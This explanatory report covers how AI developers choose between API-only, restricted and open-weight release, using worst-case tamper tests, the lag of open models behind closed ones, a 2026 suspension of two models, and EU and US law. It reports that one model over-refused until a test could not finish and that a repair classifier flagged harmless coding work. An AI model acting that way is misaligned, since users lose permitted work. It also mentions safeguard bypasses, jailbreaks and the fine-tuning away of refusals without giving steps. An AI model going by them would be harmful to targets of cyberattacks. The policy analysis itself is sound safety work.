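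The assessment covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study, which looked closely at two. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make an existing capability easier to misuse. A capability score wouldn't show this, because two models may score equally well on a subject even though a beginner may get more help from the one that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

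Thinking Machines mainly asked how much risk the release would add, while OpenAI also compared its model with a fixed level of capability. Looking only at added risk can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at a score of 70, and the best open model scores 50. If each new release beats the last by four points, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the fifth release reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

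### Why a worst-case result goes out of date

A worst-case test measures what the testers could get out of a model with the tools and training methods of the time, and those keep improving. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Better software for running agents could reduce such failures without changing the weights.

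OpenAI also acknowledges that its training sets were small and its tools simple, so its study may have underestimated what the model could do even in 2025. Since then, newer models may have made it cheaper to produce the expert-level training data that O'Brien and colleagues consider the main obstacle for an attacker. Cheaper computing also allows more attempts at each task. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer can make that many attempts unnoticed, though they might attract attention on a live system.

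The models used for comparison also become outdated. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert human hackers. Thinking Machines notes that by April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. As newer open models overtake gpt-oss, it probably adds less risk to what is already available, even as the harm someone could do with it rises.

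A developer can't undo a release, so it should release a model only if the model tests well below the danger level. A model that barely stays below that level in the developer's own worst-case test could pass it within a year or two through improvements in the surrounding software alone.

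## Choosing between API-only, restricted and open-weight release

A worst-case test measures how dangerous a model could become, but the developer still has to decide who gets access to it and in what form. The developer can serve the model only through an API or let anyone download the weights. Several kinds of restricted release fall between these two options, such as an API that only approved customers can use.

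### Four questions, in order

1. How much harm could someone do with the model after removing every safeguard?
2. How much of that harm do existing open-weight models already allow?
3. Which safeguards does the argument for releasing the model depend on?
4. Will those safeguards still work in the planned form of release?

The worst-case test comes first because its result can be enough to decide how to release the model. If a model can't give serious help with an attack even after tampering, it matters much less that its refusals are easy to remove. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and the form of release determines which ones are reliable.

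Suppose again that models become seriously dangerous at a score of 70 and that the best open-weight model scores 50. Two developers each have a model to release. Tools and training methods will improve after release, so both add a 10-point margin to their model's worst-case score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score, with margin | 48 + 10 = 58 | 85 + 10 = 95 |
| Score compared with the best open model's 50 | Slightly lower | Much higher |
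| Safeguards the argument depends on | None, for severe harm | Filters, a probe and account-level monitoring |
| Do they survive a download? | Not needed, for severe harm | No |
| Suitable release | Open weights | API with strict safeguards, or vetted customers only |

Model B's developer could try to lower the worst-case score by retraining the model without the dangerous material. If the new version scored 62, adding the margin would give 72, and its weights should stay private. If it scored 55, the developer could publish the new version's weights and keep offering the original through an API.

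The decision is harder when a model is dangerous but an existing open-weight model is just as dangerous. If the best open model also scored 85, keeping Model B closed would stop only people who couldn't or wouldn't use the other one. But models with the same overall score can still differ. Model B might be easier for a beginner to use, or it might be equally capable in cybersecurity but far more capable in biology. The developer should therefore compare the models separately for each kind of harm.

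### Options between closed and open

A company can offer one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic did this on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The two products use the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

This arrangement helps with penetration testing, where a conversation can't prove that the client agreed to the attack. A contract and an identity check can provide better evidence. But vetting takes time and tends to favour large organisations, so an independent security consultant may be left with the stricter version.

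Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5 to the public depended heavily on classifiers outside the weights. Publishing the weights would therefore amount to publishing Mythos 5 without even the safeguards that apply to its vetted partners.

| Form of release | Who gets access | What the developer can do afterwards | Who can use probes and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with strict safeguards | Any customer the developer accepts | Change the safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model | The developer |
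| API with fewer safeguards | Vetted customers | The same | The developer |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who upload training examples | Also screen the examples and delete the resulting model | The developer |
| Weights under contract | A few chosen organisations | Enforce the contract, without being sure that every copy is gone | The developer and those organisations |
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a corrected version | Anyone who runs the model |

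Giving the weights to a few organisations under contract lets them keep their data on their own systems and build safeguards that use the model's internals. Each extra copy adds to the risk of theft, so restricted release suits partners that can protect the weights about as well as the developer does.

A developer can also use several of these forms of release in sequence. Thinking Machines proposes stages such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, with wider access only when the evidence supports it. The company recognises that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The developer also has to move through the stages fairly quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

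The API-only stage before an open-weight release can be short. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot put this model on its API on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. It kept that promise, so the API stage lasted 12 days. Outsiders could test the model during that time, but if they had found a reason to withhold the weights, Moonshot would have had to break its promise to do so.

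An API stage may also give the wrong kind of evidence for deciding whether to release the weights. If the developer runs filters around the model, a few weeks without problems on the API are evidence about the filtered system, but people who download the weights will get the model without the filters. Testers therefore need access to the unfiltered model before the developer releases the weights.

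### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

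Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the reported technique. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. By June 30, it had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

The case shows the main advantage of an API. Anthropic could stop all use of the model, repair the fault without retraining the model itself, and apply the repair to every user at once, none of which a developer of an open-weight model can do. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, could test the safeguards before and after the change.

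The same control meant that one government's order to one company cut off every user in the world, while an organisation running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. A hospital that relied on the company's model for 20,000 exchanges a day would have had to handle 380,000 exchanges, or 19 days' worth, some other way. It could have switched to another American company's model, but the government could restrict that one too. A hospital outside the United States would have had the same problem and even less influence over the decision.

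The withdrawal probably also prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit. The bypass therefore gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from a downloadable model, which nobody could suspend.

These are Anthropic's own findings, and the company had an obvious interest in getting the suspension lifted. The review it describes took place in the two weeks after the order, so the government may not have had the results when it acted. A brief suspension while someone makes that comparison is easier to defend than one lasting 19 days.

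The repair, a new classifier, also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A government and a developer that had agreed in advance how to rate a bypass might have chosen a gentler response, such as setting a deadline for the fix while keeping the model available.

API customers should plan for suddenly losing access to a model. A hospital, for example, could keep a smaller open-weight model ready on its own machines, with filters it has already tested, and accept worse answers for a few weeks.

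### How much time API safeguards buy

Safeguards on closed models can limit access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. Estimates of how long that takes depend on what researchers measure.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

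The lag grows by one day every day and drops when a better open model appears. If each leading open model started 64 days behind and the next one came 90 days later, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends partly on when it was measured.

Barry measured the cybersecurity ability of open-weight models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that also tracks general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

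| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
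| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The shorter estimates call for some caution because of the gap between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is. A developer worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the cybersecurity figures than to those for general ability. But Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3 and predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may already be too long.

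Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cybersecurity seems to have shortened. AISI found that it had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, was still significantly behind the strongest closed US models.

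The value of this time depends on how quickly defenders fix vulnerable systems. Suppose that a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, and that organisations fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After three months, 51% (0.8³) would still be vulnerable. The share would fall to 26% after six months and 21% after seven. If organisations fixed only 5% a month, 70% would still be vulnerable after seven months.

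Faster updates also matter because open-weight models can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the updates, as GLM-5.3 did in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

A developer can give defenders more time by letting vetted organisations use a model before the public does. Raschka counts from public availability, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Early access would help less against biological threats, because a population can't install a patch, and new vaccines or detection systems usually take longer than a few months.

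The lag between API-only and open-weight models may change. A protected model's outputs can help other developers train models without the same protections. A developer that relies on API safeguards should therefore plan for open-weight models to match its model's abilities, and remeasure the lag for each new model.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

AISI counts privacy and independence from the provider among the main benefits of open weights. An organisation can host an open-weight model itself without sending any data to the developer. With a system like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its own records, but its prompts still pass through someone else's machines. The events of June also make independence a more practical concern than it might have seemed.

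Open weights can increase competition too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. By publishing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies serve the model on their own machines. Customers can then compare hosts on price and reliability, and switch hosts while keeping the same model.

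The open-weight models AISI tested were also cheaper to run. One long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Low prices help small security teams test their own networks, but they help attackers just as much.

People who want restrictions reply that nobody can recall published weights or monitor how people use them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, whose weights aren't public, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test.

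Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee good safeguards. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model's developer can fix such faults, but until it does, an API with careless safeguards may be little safer than open weights.

The two sides also disagree about whether capable open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI models broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this argument is overstated, because ransomware groups can change their tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

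Events in autumn 2026 provided a partial test. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) returns to an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert, who supports open models, had pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, even though the model seemed to match Mythos's abilities. Lambert expected open models to speed up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden collapse.

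A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October", and then news broke of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

A rise in disclosures can mean that attackers are finding more flaws or that defenders are finding and fixing them. The disclosures also don't show whether people used open or closed models to find the flaws. The quiet first month is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to turn a new tool into attacks. So far, events count against predictions of immediate disaster, but they don't show that releasing more capable models would be safe.

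If a developer wrongly withholds Model B, it can publish the weights a year later, with a year of benefits lost, but if it wrongly publishes them, it can't correct the mistake. This irreversibility is a good reason to wait when a model may be above the danger level, but it gives little reason to withhold Model A, whose worst-case score is far below that level. Waiting also harms people who need the weights. A special API can serve some researchers, but not a hospital that needs a model nobody else can switch off.

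### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both open-weight and closed models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models can be exempt from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the EU market as a whole.

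The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight per token. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model would be above the threshold. By contrast, training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models with 6.9 billion weights took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't have such advanced capabilities.

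The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can fine it solely for refusing to answer an information request. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office can evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests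 for information on August 24.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, or demonstrate it in some other adequate way. The code's chapter on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains several provisions that affect the form of release:

- A company may proceed with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.
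- Safeguards have to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model.
- The examples of safeguards include limiting an API to vetted users and not publishing the weights at first.
- The duty to protect a model from theft ends once its weights are public. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some existing open-weight model.

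A company can withdraw or recall only the models it still controls, so nearly all the protection for open-weight models has to come from what the company decides before release.

The provision on fine-tuning attacks is also much harder to meet with open weights. In *TamperBench*, no refusal-based safeguard both withstood the full set of attacks and left the model useful. A company that wants to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk would therefore probably have to show that the model wouldn't be too dangerous even after tampering, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

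Signatories also usually have to update the risk report for their most capable models at least every six months. If an update shows a higher risk, the developer can tighten the safeguards on an API model, but may only be able to document the problem in an open-weight model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a published model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who publish "uncensored" copies will rarely count as providers under these rules, although other laws may still apply.

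The United States relies more on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 deals with the security of advanced AI, and the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cybersecurity risks. The Next Web reported in August that the framework had so far not covered open-weight models. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and says it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

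The American reviews cover closed models, which a company could still withdraw, but oddly omit open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. One reason may be that many leading open-weight models come from China, whose developers have less reason to volunteer for an American review. The June order also shows that voluntary cooperation can quickly become compulsory, at least for an American company with a closed model.

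### Rules about methods or outcomes

A law could require companies to use specific methods, such as probes or account-level monitoring, or it could require a certain result from a model and let companies choose how to get it. The difference matters a great deal because only those who hold the weights can use internal methods.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, 2026) groups current practice into five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. A developer can use all five for an API model, but it can no longer monitor users or control access once it publishes the weights. A law that required all five would therefore ban open weights for every model it covered, including Model A, which doesn't need most of them.

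Rules that name specific methods would also cause problems for API customers. A hospital that uses a closed model can't install a probe, so a rule requiring one would force it to change suppliers or run its own model. Companies that can comply might keep using a weak probe because the law names probes, even after a better method appears.

An outcome rule could instead set a limit on how often a skilled attacker gets seriously harmful help. For an API model, testers would attack the complete system, including its filters and probes. For an open-weight model, they would first remove every safeguard a new operator could remove. Model A could pass this test with open weights, and Model B could pass it only behind an API.

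The main difficulty is measuring how often attacks succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. An inspector can check much more easily whether a company runs a monitor and keeps its logs. Companies could also prepare for a fixed test, so the attacks would have to change over time.

The EU code lists methods as examples, requires safeguards robust enough for the planned release, and recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better results. A company can therefore choose a text filter, a probe or filtered training data according to what it can control. The code also leaves a lot to judgement, because it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust".

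The duties should also depend on who holds the weights. A developer serving its own model can reasonably be responsible for how the whole system performs under attack. An API customer can be responsible for filtering what it can see, knowing its own users and responding to flags. To do this well, the customer needs information from the developer, such as the false positive rate of the developer's filters on traffic like the customer's. EU law already requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Regulators could make that duty more useful by asking for test results with the developer's filters on and off, so that customers know how much protection they still have to add.
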